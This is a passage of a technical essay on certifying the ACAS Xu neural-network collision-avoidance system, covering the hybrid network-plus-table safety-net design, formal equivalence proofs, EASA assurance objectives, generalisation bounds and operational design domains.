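*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) gives the fullest published argument, in which proofs determine where the aircraft may rely on the network. It treats the ACAS Xu lookup tables as the specification. Before flight, engineers use verifiers to find every zone where the network could give an advisory that the tables would not. The aircraft carries the network and an extract of the tables for those zones, and switches to the extract whenever an encounter enters one. The proofs support one branch of the larger argument, and the rest relies on tests, simulation and judgement.

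### The tables as the specification

Damour and colleagues consider the ten properties too few for certification and point out that nothing links them to the ACAS Xu standard. They replace them with a single condition that, in every encounter state, the network must give an advisory that the tables would give. The tables are part of the standard, so an applicant would not have to defend its own list of properties.

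The condition does not depend on whether the tables are right, so if they already contain one of the wrong turns that Bak and Tran found, this method would preserve it.

Using the tables as the specification also changes the training. Engineers normally keep some data back to test whether a network has learned a general rule or only memorised its examples. Damour and colleagues wanted their networks to memorise the table, so they trained and measured them on all of it. This leaves out only the points between table entries, which the verifiers cover.

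The networks tested had several shapes. One had the usual six hidden layers of 50 units, with 13,305 constants. Another narrowed from 128 units to 64, 32 and 16, with 11,717 constants. The narrowing shape matched the tables better, and networks that predicted the scores did better than networks that predicted the advisory directly.

Agreement was worst at short range, where it matters most. When the intruder is more than 10,000 feet away, the tables give "clear of conflict" in 95% of cases, so a network can match them in most cases by rarely alerting. Below 5,000 feet, the tables give "clear of conflict" in only 15% of cases and strong turns in 74%. Some of their scores at this range also jump from 0 to 15,000 over a short distance, which is hard for a small network to reproduce.

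*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports a larger gap, with the networks it examines agreeing with the tables only 57 to 70% of the time in states that require an avoidance manoeuvre. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence, and the hybrid design does not rely on it.

### Finding the zones where the network and the tables differ

Damour and colleagues use neighbouring points of the tables' grid as the corners of a box, so that the boxes fill the whole input space. For each box they compare two sets:

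- the advisories that the tables give at the corners of the box;
- the advisories that the network could give anywhere inside it.

The box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is one that the tables give at a corner. For example, if the tables give "weak left" at every corner, the network must give "weak left" at every point inside. If some corners have "weak left" and others "clear of conflict", the network may give either.

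Running the network at a few points cannot establish the second set, so the group used verifiers in two stages. They first ran DeepPoly, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, much as α,β-CROWN does. DeepPoly is fast, but its loose bounds mean it can only pass a box or leave it undecided. The group then ran Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, on the undecided boxes. A box that still does not pass goes into the safety net, the stored extract of the tables.

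In flight, a check module determines whether the current state falls in a stored box. If it does, the controller uses the table's scores; otherwise, it runs the network. The check module and the safety net contain no machine learning, so engineers can develop them under DO-178C like any other avionics software.

With five inputs there are about 36.8 million boxes. The group fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and set τ to zero, meaning the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes with three dimensions: distance, direction and relative heading. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each candidate design, and Reluplex and Planet took 48 to 63 hours. The difficult boxes were mostly those in which the tables' advisory is a turn, because competing advisories have close scores there.

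### How much memory the hybrid saves

The group gives the size of the full tables as 4 GB. Pagetti (2023), in slides on the same hybrid design, gives 3 MB for the networks that replace them. (The 2021 paper mentions 150 MB in its introduction, but 45 networks of this size need only about 2.4 MB.)

The safety net adds little to this, at least for the case the group examined. Each failed box takes 24 bytes, enough for the coordinates of two opposite corners. Dividing the reported sizes by 24 gives the number of boxes:

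| Network | Size of the failed boxes | Failed boxes | Share of 304,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published networks from 2017 | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 13% |
| Six layers of 50 units, retrained | 4.1 kB | about 170 | 0.06% |
| Narrowing shape | 4.0 kB | about 170 | 0.05% |

The published networks probably did so much worse because their designers trained them on an early prototype of the tables. The comparison shows that a proof about those networks would be worth very little to a manufacturer that has to match the current standard.

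The 24 bytes record only where a box is. Storing the scores at its eight corners would take up to 80 more bytes, at two bytes per score. The safety net of the retrained networks would still be smaller than 20 kB.

A net for all speeds would be larger. If boxes failed at the same rate everywhere, the retrained networks would have about 21,000 failed boxes at τ = 0. Storing their coordinates at 40 bytes per box would take 0.8 MB. For the published networks, the same calculation gives 196 MB, more than the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues suggested as a practical limit. The saving therefore depends on a close match between the network and the tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies how a network's depth, width, activation function and output format affect the size of the net. It also releases the first reproducible safety nets, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS.

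A safety net can also store single points instead of boxes. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparse table of the points where the networks are known to fail, and presents the result as a framework for "100 % assurance of small neural networks". If the system can receive inputs between the stored points, however, engineers still need a proof that covers those inputs. Rounding the inputs to the grid, as Bak and Tran do, would remove that need.

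Decision diagrams can avoid the problem altogether. A binary decision diagram is a network of yes-or-no questions that stores identical parts only once, and it can represent a finite table exactly. If the diagram is small and fast enough for an aircraft's computer, the manufacturer does not need a neural network or proofs about one.

### What the equivalence check does not cover

Damour and colleagues conclude that they formally guarantee outputs "exactly the same as LUT" (the lookup tables), but their condition guarantees somewhat less, for three reasons.

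The proofs hold for one pair of speeds. The group argues that these speeds represent the worst case most of the time, because the tables give similar advisories when an aircraft flies slower. But in three of the four collisions that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the intruder flies at 1,100 feet per second or more, far above the 414 used in the proofs. A check at those higher speeds would show whether the wrong turns came from the tables or from compression. In 2021, checking all speeds would have required 121 times as many boxes and, at the same rate, eight to ten months of computing for each design. Verifiers are much faster now, so an applicant could probably run that check today.

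The condition is also weak where advisories meet. In 87% of the boxes, the tables give a single advisory, and the network must match it. In the other 13%, the network may give any advisory that the tables give at a corner of the box. If one corner has "strong left" and another has "strong right", the network may advise "strong left" right beside the "strong right" corner. It may also switch between the two as the aircraft moves. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS failed under position errors because of boxes like these.

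The last gap arises because ACAS Xu adds up weighted scores over several possible states before it picks an advisory. A network can choose the same advisory as the table in every single state and still choose differently after the addition. Here is an invented example with two equally likely states, in which the lowest score wins:

| | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
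|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10.5 |
| State B | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Average | 11.5 | 12 | 12 | 11.25 |

The table and the network both rank left first in state A and right first in state B, so the network passes the check. But when the scores are averaged over the two states, the table ranks left first and the network ranks right first. A stricter condition would limit how far the network's scores can differ from the table's, and more boxes would fail it.

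### The assurance case

A certification authority needs an explanation of why a proof about boxes matters. Damour and colleagues give one in an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence on a system's design, development and tested behaviour to justify a claim about that system. Their case has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the guidance for developing aircraft systems.

The notation comes from RESSAC, a European project on alternative ways to certify aircraft systems. Each step of the argument can contain:

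- a claim, which the applicant wants the authority to accept;
- evidence, such as a test report or the output of a verifier;
- reasoning, which explains how the evidence or smaller claims support the claim;
- backing, which gives grounds for trusting the reasoning;
- a defeater, which describes circumstances in which the claim could be false.

The argument uses the proofs to support its robustness claim, which is that the developers have identified and mitigated the real situations that the network cannot handle. The verifiers' results are the evidence that the developers found all such situations, and switching to the tables mitigates them. A failed proof is as useful as a successful one because it adds a box to the safety net. By contrast, when a proof of one of the ten properties fails, the engineer must decide whether to retrain the network or drop the property.

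In the part on validation, which covers whether the specification fits the system's purpose, the group raises the defeater that conformity to standardised data may not be enough, because nobody can trace the network's behaviour to its constants. This challenges a possible argument that a faithful copy of the tables needs no further validation because the authorities have already accepted them. The group responds to the defeater with simulated flights that compare the hybrid controller with the original tables in many encounter geometries.

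In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of argument into reusable patterns for ED-324/ARP6983, the planned industry standard, and apply them to ACAS Xu. They caution that they interpreted the standard's unfinished draft freely and that parts of the argument may have to change.

Other researchers have worked on the step from the trained network to the aircraft's computer. A workshop programme from ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, lists a talk by Eric Jenn on an exact implementation of ACAS Xu under the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983. Proofs about the trained network would also hold for an implementation that computes exactly what the network computes. Valot, Fabre and colleagues point out in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that EASA's concept paper and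 the draft standard set only high-level objectives for this step.

### The argument as a tree of claims

The tree below summarizes the argument for the hybrid controller and extends it to the whole aircraft. The grouping of claims is an interpretation. Each mark shows the main kind of evidence a claim would rest on, whether or not anyone has produced that evidence yet.

- The installed system reduces collision risk acceptably.
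  - The tables reduce collision risk acceptably.
    - The encounter model and penalties behind the tables are realistic (judged).
    - The tables prevent enough collisions across many encounters (simulated).
  - The hybrid controller gives the advisories that the tables would give.
    - At τ = 0 and the two fixed speeds, the network gives only corner advisories in every box outside the safety net (proved).
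    - The same safety net is sufficient at other speeds and values of τ (judged).
    - The controller still agrees with the tables when it combines several weighted states (simulated).
    - The check module recognises every stored box, and the safety net returns the right scores (tested).
    - The verifiers gave correct answers (judged).
  - The aircraft's computer runs the same network that the verifiers analysed.
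    - The conversion has not changed the network's advisories (tested).
  - The rest of the system does its part.
    - The sensors are accurate enough (tested).
    - The aircraft or its remote pilot follows each advisory in time (simulated).
    - The encounters in service resemble those the designers planned for (judged).

A proof supports one of the eleven claims at the ends of the branches. The top claim depends on every branch, so the proof cannot make up for a weak claim elsewhere. For example, if the sensors report an intruder in the wrong place, the controller will give the table's advisory for that place.

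An applicant could also prove some of the other claims. They could run the equivalence check at all speeds and values of τ, and prove that the conversion preserves the network's output. A closed-loop proof could support part of the claim that the tables prevent collisions. The claim that the encounter model is realistic will always need data and judgement, because it depends on how well the model matches the world.

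### What MLEAP found

EASA's MLEAP project used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases. *MLEAP Final Report*, the project's May 2024 summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes the aim as a model that completely fits the lookup tables. They compared several such models and data sets, some from Airbus and some open-source.

The ACAS Xu data are tables with few dimensions, which should be much easier to assess than images or speech. Galibert and colleagues tested methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative, and found none that could do it alone. They had identified more than fifteen factors that influence the answer, and no method could isolate even some of them. They call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and say it needs rigorous expert analysis, but they found the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods.

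They also reviewed mathematical bounds on how much worse a network may perform on new data than in training. For some bounds based on the size of the network's weights, networks with better bounds tended to perform worse on new data.

These findings strengthen the case for checking equivalence. Where a finite table defines the right answer, a verifier can compare the network with the table one box of inputs at a time, so the applicant doesn't need a statistical bound or a representative sample. MLEAP's other two test cases, transcribing air traffic control speech and detecting damage in photographs, have no such table. EASA used preliminary results from the project to improve the draft of Issue 02 of its concept paper.

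### The arithmetic of partial evidence

Let F be the event that the installed controller, at some point in an encounter, gives an advisory that the tables would not give. Let A mean that every assumption behind the proof is true. Then

P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)

Neither P(A) nor P(F | not A) can exceed 1, so

P(F) ≤ P(not A) + P(F | A)

The probability of failure is at most the probability that some assumption is false, plus the probability of failure when all the assumptions hold. A proof affects only the second term. The first term here measures doubt about the design rather than how often something happens in flight, because the assumption that the fixed speeds represent the others is either true or false.

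The following numbers are invented:

| Assumption | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|
| The two fixed speeds represent all others | 0.020 |
| Inputs in flight stay within the checked range | 0.005 |
| The conversion preserves the advisories | 0.004 |
| The verifiers gave correct answers | 0.001 |

The probability that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum, 0.030. If testing alone had left P(F | A) at 0.010, the bound on P(F) would be 0.040. A proof reduces P(F | A) to zero, which lowers the bound by a quarter, to 0.030. Further proofs about the same boxes cannot lower it.

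If the applicant extends the proof to all speeds, the argument no longer depends on the assumption about speeds, and the bound falls to 0.010. In this example, the extension lowers the bound by twice as much as the original proof did. An applicant can therefore use the calculation to decide where to focus effort, even when the individual numbers are rough guesses.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every false assumption as a certain failure. Simulating the complete system can tighten it. Suppose simulation shows that, even with a false assumption, the controller departs from the tables in at most one encounter in a hundred. The first term then shrinks from 0.030 to 0.0003. A proof that relies on the assumptions cannot show how often the controller departs from the tables when they are false, which is a strong reason to keep testing after a successful proof.

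The result must also be combined with the risk from the tables themselves, because even if P(F) were zero, the aircraft would still have the near mid-air collisions that the tables allow.

### Should proofs replace tests?

Most people working on this would use proofs alongside tests. Katz and colleagues argue against relying on simulation alone, which supports adding proofs but not dropping simulation. In its worked example, MathWorks formally verifies the 45 networks, then integrates them into a system model and tests that model in complete encounters.

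NASA researchers take a similar position in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a report meant to inform the FAA and the industry. It lists the evidence they consider relevant and necessary for networks that do not change after training, which include the ACAS Xu networks. The list includes formal methods alongside evidence on requirements, data, performance, implementation and integration. The report does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, so an applicant cannot use it to decide how many tests a proof could replace.

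Damour and colleagues go further towards replacing tests with proofs. EASA's guidance would normally expect a separate set of test data, but they rely on checking every box instead. This is reasonable for a question about equivalence, since checking a sample of the table cannot reveal more than checking all of it. They still use simulated flights, and they planned to add reachability analysis and trials on an embedded computer.

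Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose combining verification with operating experience, which suggests that a proof could reduce the amount of testing without ending it. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a controller either has no fault or has one that appears in a fraction p of encounters. If q is the initial confidence that there is no fault, then after n encounters without a failure the confidence is

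q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

If p were one in 1,000, a number chosen for illustration, an engineer who starts out 50% confident would need about 6,900 encounters without a failure to reach 99.9%. If a proof had already raised her confidence to 99%, she would need only about 2,300, a third as many.

How much the proof reduces testing depends on how rare the fault is and whether the proof covers it. In encounters where the aircraft lost vertical separation partway through, Bak and Tran's random tests found a collision about once in 21 million. For a fault that rare, the same calculation requires about 145 million encounters without the proof and 49 million with it. A proof at one pair of speeds gives little reason to start at 99% confidence when most of the encounters will be at other speeds.

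## Which claims about the training data stay informal?

The main claim that stays informal is that the tables used to train the ACAS Xu networks are right. A computer calculated these tables, so they contain no sensor noise or labelling mistakes, and engineers can compare a network with them at every grid point. But the designers chose the model of aircraft motion, the probabilities and the penalties behind the tables, and a proof about a network does not check those choices. The tables also contain no scores between grid points, so engineers need another rule for what a network should return there.

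### Data without sensors or labels

Training data usually consist of measurements and human labels. For example, a team training a network to find runways in camera images has to collect photographs and mark the runway in each one, and it will make some mistakes. For ACAS Xu, however, the score in the table is by definition the one the network should return.

An engineer can check all of the data instead of a sample. Running the appropriate network once for each of the 120 million states takes about 1.6 trillion multiplications, which a desktop computer can finish in minutes. Julian and colleagues reported a 2.02% disagreement across all the states, so the figure has no sampling error.

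### Between the grid points

An aircraft is hardly ever exactly at a grid point. One way to find its scores is to take those of the nearest point. Another is to interpolate, which means blending the scores of the surrounding points in proportion to how close they are. The two rules can lead to different advisories. In this invented example, the lowest score wins:

| Distance to intruder | Left turn | Clear of conflict | Advisory |
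|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 10 | 11 | Left turn |
| 2,000 ft | 16 | 12 | Clear of conflict |

With the nearest-point rule, the advisory changes halfway, at 1,500 feet, but with interpolation it changes at 1,200 feet, where both scores are 11.2. A network that advises a left turn at 1,400 feet is therefore correct under only one of the rules.

Interpolating between two grid points can produce an advisory that neither point has. Suppose left, right and "clear of conflict" score 10, 16 and 12 at one grid point, and 16, 10 and 12 at the next. Halfway between them, both turns score 13, so "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and is chosen. Damour and colleagues accept only advisories that the tables give at a corner of the box, so their check would reject a network that reproduced the interpolated scores exactly.

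The simulations by Julian and colleagues used the table's scores at the nearest grid point, whereas the system that Jeannin and colleagues examined interpolates between points. An applicant must choose which rule defines a correct answer and defend that choice. Neither rule gives exactly the scores that a table computed on a finer grid would have given.

Rounding the inputs removes this question from the proof. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) puts a rounding step like Bak and Tran's in front of an already trained network, so the network receives only grid points. To check a property, engineers run the network on every grid point within the property's bounds. A single pass over the grid can check many properties, and it takes about the same time whatever they are. However, the network's output now jumps from cell to cell like the table's, and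 loses the smooth interpolation that probably helped the large network in simulation. Engineers must also still judge whether the grid is fine enough.

### Are the tables right?

For surrogate models, which imitate a slower or larger reference model, EASA cites the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' definitions of verification and validation. Verification establishes that a model is mathematically correct with respect to a reference model, and validation determines how well a model represents empirical data. By these definitions, a proof that a network matches the tables is only verification, and the tables still need validation.

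Some of the work on the tables is verification too. An independent program could recompute every score from the designers' equations to check that the tables solve the designers' model correctly, up to rounding. The program would need the original table of hundreds of gigabytes, because the 2 GB version omits many of the states that the equations refer to.

No calculation can show which costs are correct, because they express how many unnecessary alerts are worth one avoided near mid-air collision. If a near mid-air collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01, a single alert is worthwhile only when it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. Halving the cost of an alert lowers that threshold to half a point, so the system alerts more often. The designers have to propose a balance, and the authority has to accept it.

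Engineers can compare the motion model and its probabilities with recorded flights. This gives statistical evidence about past traffic, which may differ from the traffic that drones will meet.

### EASA's rules for surrogate models

EASA applies all its learning assurance objectives to surrogate models and adds two more. It mostly has physical simulations in mind, such as engine or structural models that take too long to run. The ACAS Xu networks are a slightly odd fit, because they save memory rather than computing time. But they raise the same issue, because all their training data comes from a calculated reference.

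Objective SU-01 requires the applicant to capture the accuracy and fidelity of the reference model. EASA wants the surrogate's accuracy to match the reference model's credibility, or the applicant to compensate for the difference. This matters most when the surrogate completely replaces the reference model, as the networks would replace the tables.

For ACAS Xu, the accuracy of the reference is hard to define because a score is an expected cost, which nobody can measure in flight. An applicant could estimate the numerical error by recomputing part of the table on a finer grid and seeing how far the scores move. It could also test the whole design, though only on recorded encounters, by replaying them and counting how often the tables' advice would have prevented a near mid-air collision.

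Under SU-02, the applicant must identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty that a surrogate introduces. EASA explains that replacing a physics-based model with a learned one is "another step away from reality". The ACAS Xu networks are several steps away, because the designers modelled real traffic, solved the model on a grid, thinned the resulting table and trained networks on what was left. Each step can introduce errors, and comparing the networks with the thinned table can reveal only those from the last step.

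Proofs are useful for SU-02 because they can replace a vague worry about the last step with a list of zones where the network and the table disagree. Damour and colleagues then use stored extracts of the table to mitigate the disagreement. EASA also warns that strong discontinuities can make a surrogate hard to define. The ACAS Xu designers had this problem when their networks could not reproduce the sharp edges of the penalty on "clear of conflict".

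EASA prefers test data from the real world, with synthetic data where appropriate, but allows a surrogate's test data to come entirely from the reference model. Such tests can reveal where the network departs from the tables, but not a fault that both share. Suppose the designers had entered a turn rate of 5 degrees per second instead of 3. The tables would be computed for a drone that turns faster than the real one, so their alerts would come too late. The network would learn the same late alerts and pass every test drawn from the tables. To find the mistake, engineers would need a source independent of the tables, such as recorded flights or a separately built simulator.

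### The data objectives

Objective DM-07 requires the applicant to verify the data throughout the project. EASA gives anticipated means of compliance for five qualities: completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence. Engineers can prove something about each quality for the ACAS Xu tables, but seldom the most important part.

EASA suggests assessing completeness by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each. The tables pass this test by construction, since every box of the grid has a state at each corner. Deciding whether the boxes are small enough takes judgement. The designers could measure the effect of thinning the original table by comparing it with the thinned version at every state they dropped.

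Representativeness is harder to establish. EASA wants the data to be an independent sample from the right distribution, and it mentions standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, for checking this. A grid gives rare combinations of speeds and angles as much weight as common ones, so it is not a sample of flights. This would not matter if a network matched the tables everywhere, because it would make no errors under any distribution of traffic. If some errors remain, their frequency in flight depends on which situations drones encounter. The large network's error rate was about 2% overall but 6 to 10% where the table called for a turn, so the error rate in an encounter made up mostly of turns would be three to five times the average.

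The imbalance between quiet and dangerous states also affects training. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium's full report on EASA's MLEAP research project, describes two attempts to reduce the effect of unbalanced data on an ACAS Xu network. Neither clearly improved the network's performance on new data.

EASA lists faulty sensors, annotation mistakes, data-cleaning errors and errors from relying on a single source among the threats to accuracy. The tables involve no sensors or annotators, but they are a single source. Cleaning errors are also possible, because the designers removed the penalty on "clear of conflict" from the training data. An engineer can prove that the removal did no harm by adding the penalty back to the cleaned scores and comparing the result with the original table in every state.

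For traceability, EASA wants an unambiguous trail from each data set to its source, and every operation along the way must be reproducible. A manufacturer can rerun the operations and compare the files bit by bit. But the trail would probably end at the published tables unless their developers also supplied the models and settings used to produce them. EASA also requires timeliness, meaning confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. The 2017 networks would fail this requirement because they learned from a prototype that predates the standard.

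The fifth quality, independence, means that a safety-related application's test data must share no points with the training and validation data. A program can prove this by comparing the files, but the test may still be too easy. If engineers hold back every tenth state of the table, most of each held-back state's neighbours stay in the training data. In smooth regions, its scores are close to the average of theirs, so the network can predict them easily. New states between the grid points, with newly computed scores, would make a harder test. An applicant who trains on the whole table, as Damour and colleagues did, would have to persuade EASA that checking every box can adequately replace a test set.

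DM-08 is a final review of the data and the domain, which the applicant can finish only after verifying the inference model on its target computer. EASA wants confirmation that the data sets meet their requirements and that the test data cover the whole ODD. For a grid, a program can check both by counting. EASA also wants confirmation that the applicant identified the input space correctly, which counting cannot establish. The seven variables in the horizontal tables do not include the intruder's rate of turn, so an intruder that flies straight and one that has just begun to turn towards the ownship can be in the same state and get the same scores. Storing ten turn rates would make the table ten times as large, which is a practical reason to leave the variable out. Judging whether the omission is safe requires simulation and flight data.

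### Generalisation bounds (LM-04 and LM-14)

A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as it did in development. Under LM-04, the applicant has to provide a numerical bound on the difference, which EASA calls the generalisation gap:

G = |operational error − training error|

A network with a small gap can still have a large error. For example, one that is wrong 30% of the time in both settings has a gap of zero.

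Bounds of this kind come with a probability. The applicant shows that the gap is below some value except with probability δ, where δ is the chance of having drawn a misleading set of training data. EASA gives one based on the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

G < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training samples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. Lines can divide the corners of a triangle in every possible way, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

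This example uses one ACAS Xu network, a million samples and a δ of one in a million, with the number of constants, 13,305, as d. This may understate d in the network's favor, because the VC dimension of deep ReLU networks can be larger than the number of constants.

- 2n/d is about 150.3, and its natural logarithm is 5.01.
- Multiplying by 13,305 gives about 66,700.
- ln(1/δ) adds only 13.8.
- Dividing by a million gives 0.0667, and the square root is about 0.26.

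According to this bound, a network that disagrees with its table on 2% of the training states could disagree on 28% of states in operation, which is too loose to use. Accepting a larger δ would barely help, because nearly all of the total comes from the network's flexibility. Reducing the gap between the two rates to 0.01 would take about 1.65 billion samples per network, but the whole table has only 120 million states for all 45 networks. The formula also assumes random samples from the inputs that occur in operation, so strictly speaking it does not apply to training on a grid.

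EASA recognises the problem. It observes that a neural network usually needs an impractical quantity of training data before such a bound becomes useful, and suggests that applicants meanwhile derive a bound from the test data. A simple one is Hoeffding's inequality:

|operational error − test error| < √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With a million test samples and the same δ, the bound is about 0.0027, nearly a hundred times smaller. It is smaller because it covers only one network, which the engineers fixed before they looked at the test data, whereas the VC bound has to hold for every network that training might have produced. Testing several finished networks raises the bound only slightly, to 0.0033 for the best of a thousand.

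LM-14 then requires the applicant to check the promised bound against the test data. With a VC bound of 0.26, this check would be almost meaningless, since a network that failed on a quarter of the test states would still pass. The MLEAP Consortium reports better results with some other bounds, which were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. It also notes that generalisation bounds depend on assumptions about data quality.

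A test-set bound has the same weakness. It limits the average error over the distribution the test samples came from, so it applies in flight only if real traffic has that distribution. It also does not limit the error in any particular kind of encounter. If a million simulated encounters end without a collision, the collision rate is below one in 72,000 encounters with the same δ. Bak and Tran's networks had about one collision in 88,000 random encounters at equal height, which is below that limit.

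Proofs can tighten a statistical bound. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows in theory that the improvement depends on how much of the input distribution the proofs cover. (PAC, "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for such guarantees.) Suppose proofs exclude errors in 90% of the states that occur in flight. Errors can then occur only in the other 10%, and if all million tests fall there, the bound shrinks from 0.0027 to 0.00027. But the 90% figure would have to come from flight data, so the bound would still depend on the claim that the data are representative. The Reluplex proofs that restrict an advisory cover about 0.0012% of the input space, and they would hardly change the bound unless traffic is heavily concentrated there.

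*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses an exhaustive check instead of probability. It tests the network at every grid point and stores a correction wherever the network is wrong. The paper claims that this makes the generalisation gap exactly zero for all valid grid inputs, and that the method satisfies LM-04 by construction and LM-14 automatically. The claim is sound only for a system that rounds its inputs to the grid. It also depends on the grid being a "meaningful" division of the input space, which an expert has to judge.

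### Proving the error region by region

Engineers can also prove a bound on the error between data points. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a Collins Aerospace method for networks that approximate a function with a few well-defined, bounded inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. Where the proof fails, engineers generate new data and divide the region further, following rules that keep the amount of new data small. Collins Aerospace demonstrated the method on an avionics function.

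Any such proof needs some knowledge of how the correct function behaves between data points. Suppose the correct score is 10 at one point and 12 at another 100 feet away, and engineers know that the score changes by at most 0.05 per foot. The correct score must then stay between 8.5 and 13.5 along the line between the two points. If a verifier shows that the network's score stays between 9.8 and 12.2 there, the error is at most 3.7, so the proof fails if the threshold is 2.

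The engineers now compute the correct score at the midpoint and get 11. In the left half, the correct score must lie between 9.25 and 11.75. If the network's output stays between 9.8 and 11.1 there, its error is at most 1.95. If the output stays between 10.9 and 12.2 in the right half, the error there is also at most 1.95, so both halves pass.

For ACAS Xu, adding a data point between grid points requires recomputing part of the table. An applicant could avoid this by declaring the interpolated table to be the correct function. In each box, an interpolated score lies between the lowest and highest scores at the corners, so the applicant would not need to assume anything about how fast it changes. The fast verifier that Damour and colleagues used took about 15 minutes for 304,000 boxes, which suggests a manageable time of about 30 hours for all 36.8 million boxes at τ = 0.

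The method is harder to apply at short range, where some scores jump sharply. Even if the network follows the interpolated scores closely, comparing the two ranges of scores in a box that spans a jump cannot show that the error is small unless the box is split many times. The method therefore works best where the tables are smooth, which is also where the networks are least likely to be wrong.

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used the same basic idea with a tool called Tiler and measured the effect of region size. Smaller regions give tighter bounds, but there are more of them to check. Above a certain size, the total time rises again as regions grow. Tiler also requires an exact model of how states of the world become inputs to the network, which is simple for a table of distances and angles but hard for a camera.

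Unlike a test-set bound, a proof over regions limits the worst error regardless of how often each state occurs, so an applicant doesn't have to show that the data represent real traffic. But the proof limits errors in scores, and the aircraft follows advisories. If the error in every score is below 2, the network is certain to choose the same advisory as the reference only where the best advisory leads the second best by at least 4. The best two advisories in the ACAS Xu tables often have nearly equal scores, so engineers would have to prove a very small error limit or prove something about the advisories directly.

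## Which claims about the operational domain and the surrounding system stay informal?

A proof about an ACAS Xu network cannot show that engineers have listed the right operating conditions, or that the sensors, pilots and other aircraft around the network will behave as the proof assumes. Experts have to judge the list. The main evidence about the surrounding system comes from simulating millions of encounters, and the result depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles the traffic that drones will meet.

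### The proof's box, the ODD and the airspace

The applicant must compare the box of inputs that a proof covers with the conditions in which the network is meant to work. Some of the traffic that the aircraft encounters in flight may fall outside both.

EASA defines the operational domain (OD) as the conditions under which the complete system should function as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component, in finer detail. It lists operating parameters, gives a range and a distribution for each, and records where one parameter's range depends on another's value.

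Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and traces them to the operational domain (OD) where it can. A parameter's range may be narrower in the ODD than in the OD if the network performs well enough only in part of the OD range. Occasionally it may be wider, because training on a wider range can improve the network. EASA expects the parameters to come from industry standards and wants experts to review them. Under DM-08, the applicant reassesses the ODD late in the project, when testing may have revealed a condition that nobody listed.

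Two published ODDs for collision avoidance differ substantially. One comes from the MLEAP project. The other, from *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* by a group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is for the HorizontalCAS network in PyCASX, an open-source imitation of ACAS X.

| | Inputs of the published ACAS Xu networks | MLEAP's ODD | DLR's ODD |
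|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 499 to 185,318 ft | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Ownship speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 50 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 100 s | 0 to 101 s | 0 to 60 s |
| Turn rate the ownship can reach | not an input | not listed | at least 3°/s |

(The DLR paper labels MLEAP's speeds as feet per minute, but 1,200 feet per minute is only 12 knots, so the unit must be feet per second.)

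A proof over every input of the published networks would cover only the nearest third of MLEAP's distance range. An applicant who adopted DLR's speed limit of 600 knots, by contrast, could exclude three of the four collisions that Bak and Tran describe as out of scope, because the intruder flies faster than that. But airliners in a strong jet stream sometimes exceed 600 knots over the ground, and they would still be in the airspace.

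An encounter can also leave the scope of a proof while every input looks normal. If an intruder begins to turn three miles away, a proof about a single advisory still holds at each moment, but a closed-loop proof that assumes straight flight no longer applies. MLEAP's ODD has no parameter for such a turn. DLR's allows the intruder up to 1.5 g of horizontal acceleration. If that includes sideways acceleration, an intruder at 400 feet per second could turn at almost 7 degrees per second, more than twice the rate of the ownship's strongest turn. Such an intruder could chase the ownship into a collision, so nobody could prove separation over that entire ODD.

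Multiple intruders are a different problem, because each run of a network considers only one. DLR's operational domain allows up to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile. At that density, about 19 aircraft would be within the ten-mile range of the ACAS Xu networks.

Climbing affects the networks through τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. If the ownship climbs at 2,000 feet per minute towards an intruder flying level 1,100 feet above it, it comes within 100 feet vertically after 30 seconds, so τ is 30. If the ownship then levels off, the aircraft never lose vertical separation. If it instead doubles its climb rate, τ immediately drops to 15. Bak and Tran's model either keeps τ at zero or counts it down steadily, so their proofs do not cover an aircraft that changes its climb rate during the encounter.

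### How DLR derived an ODD

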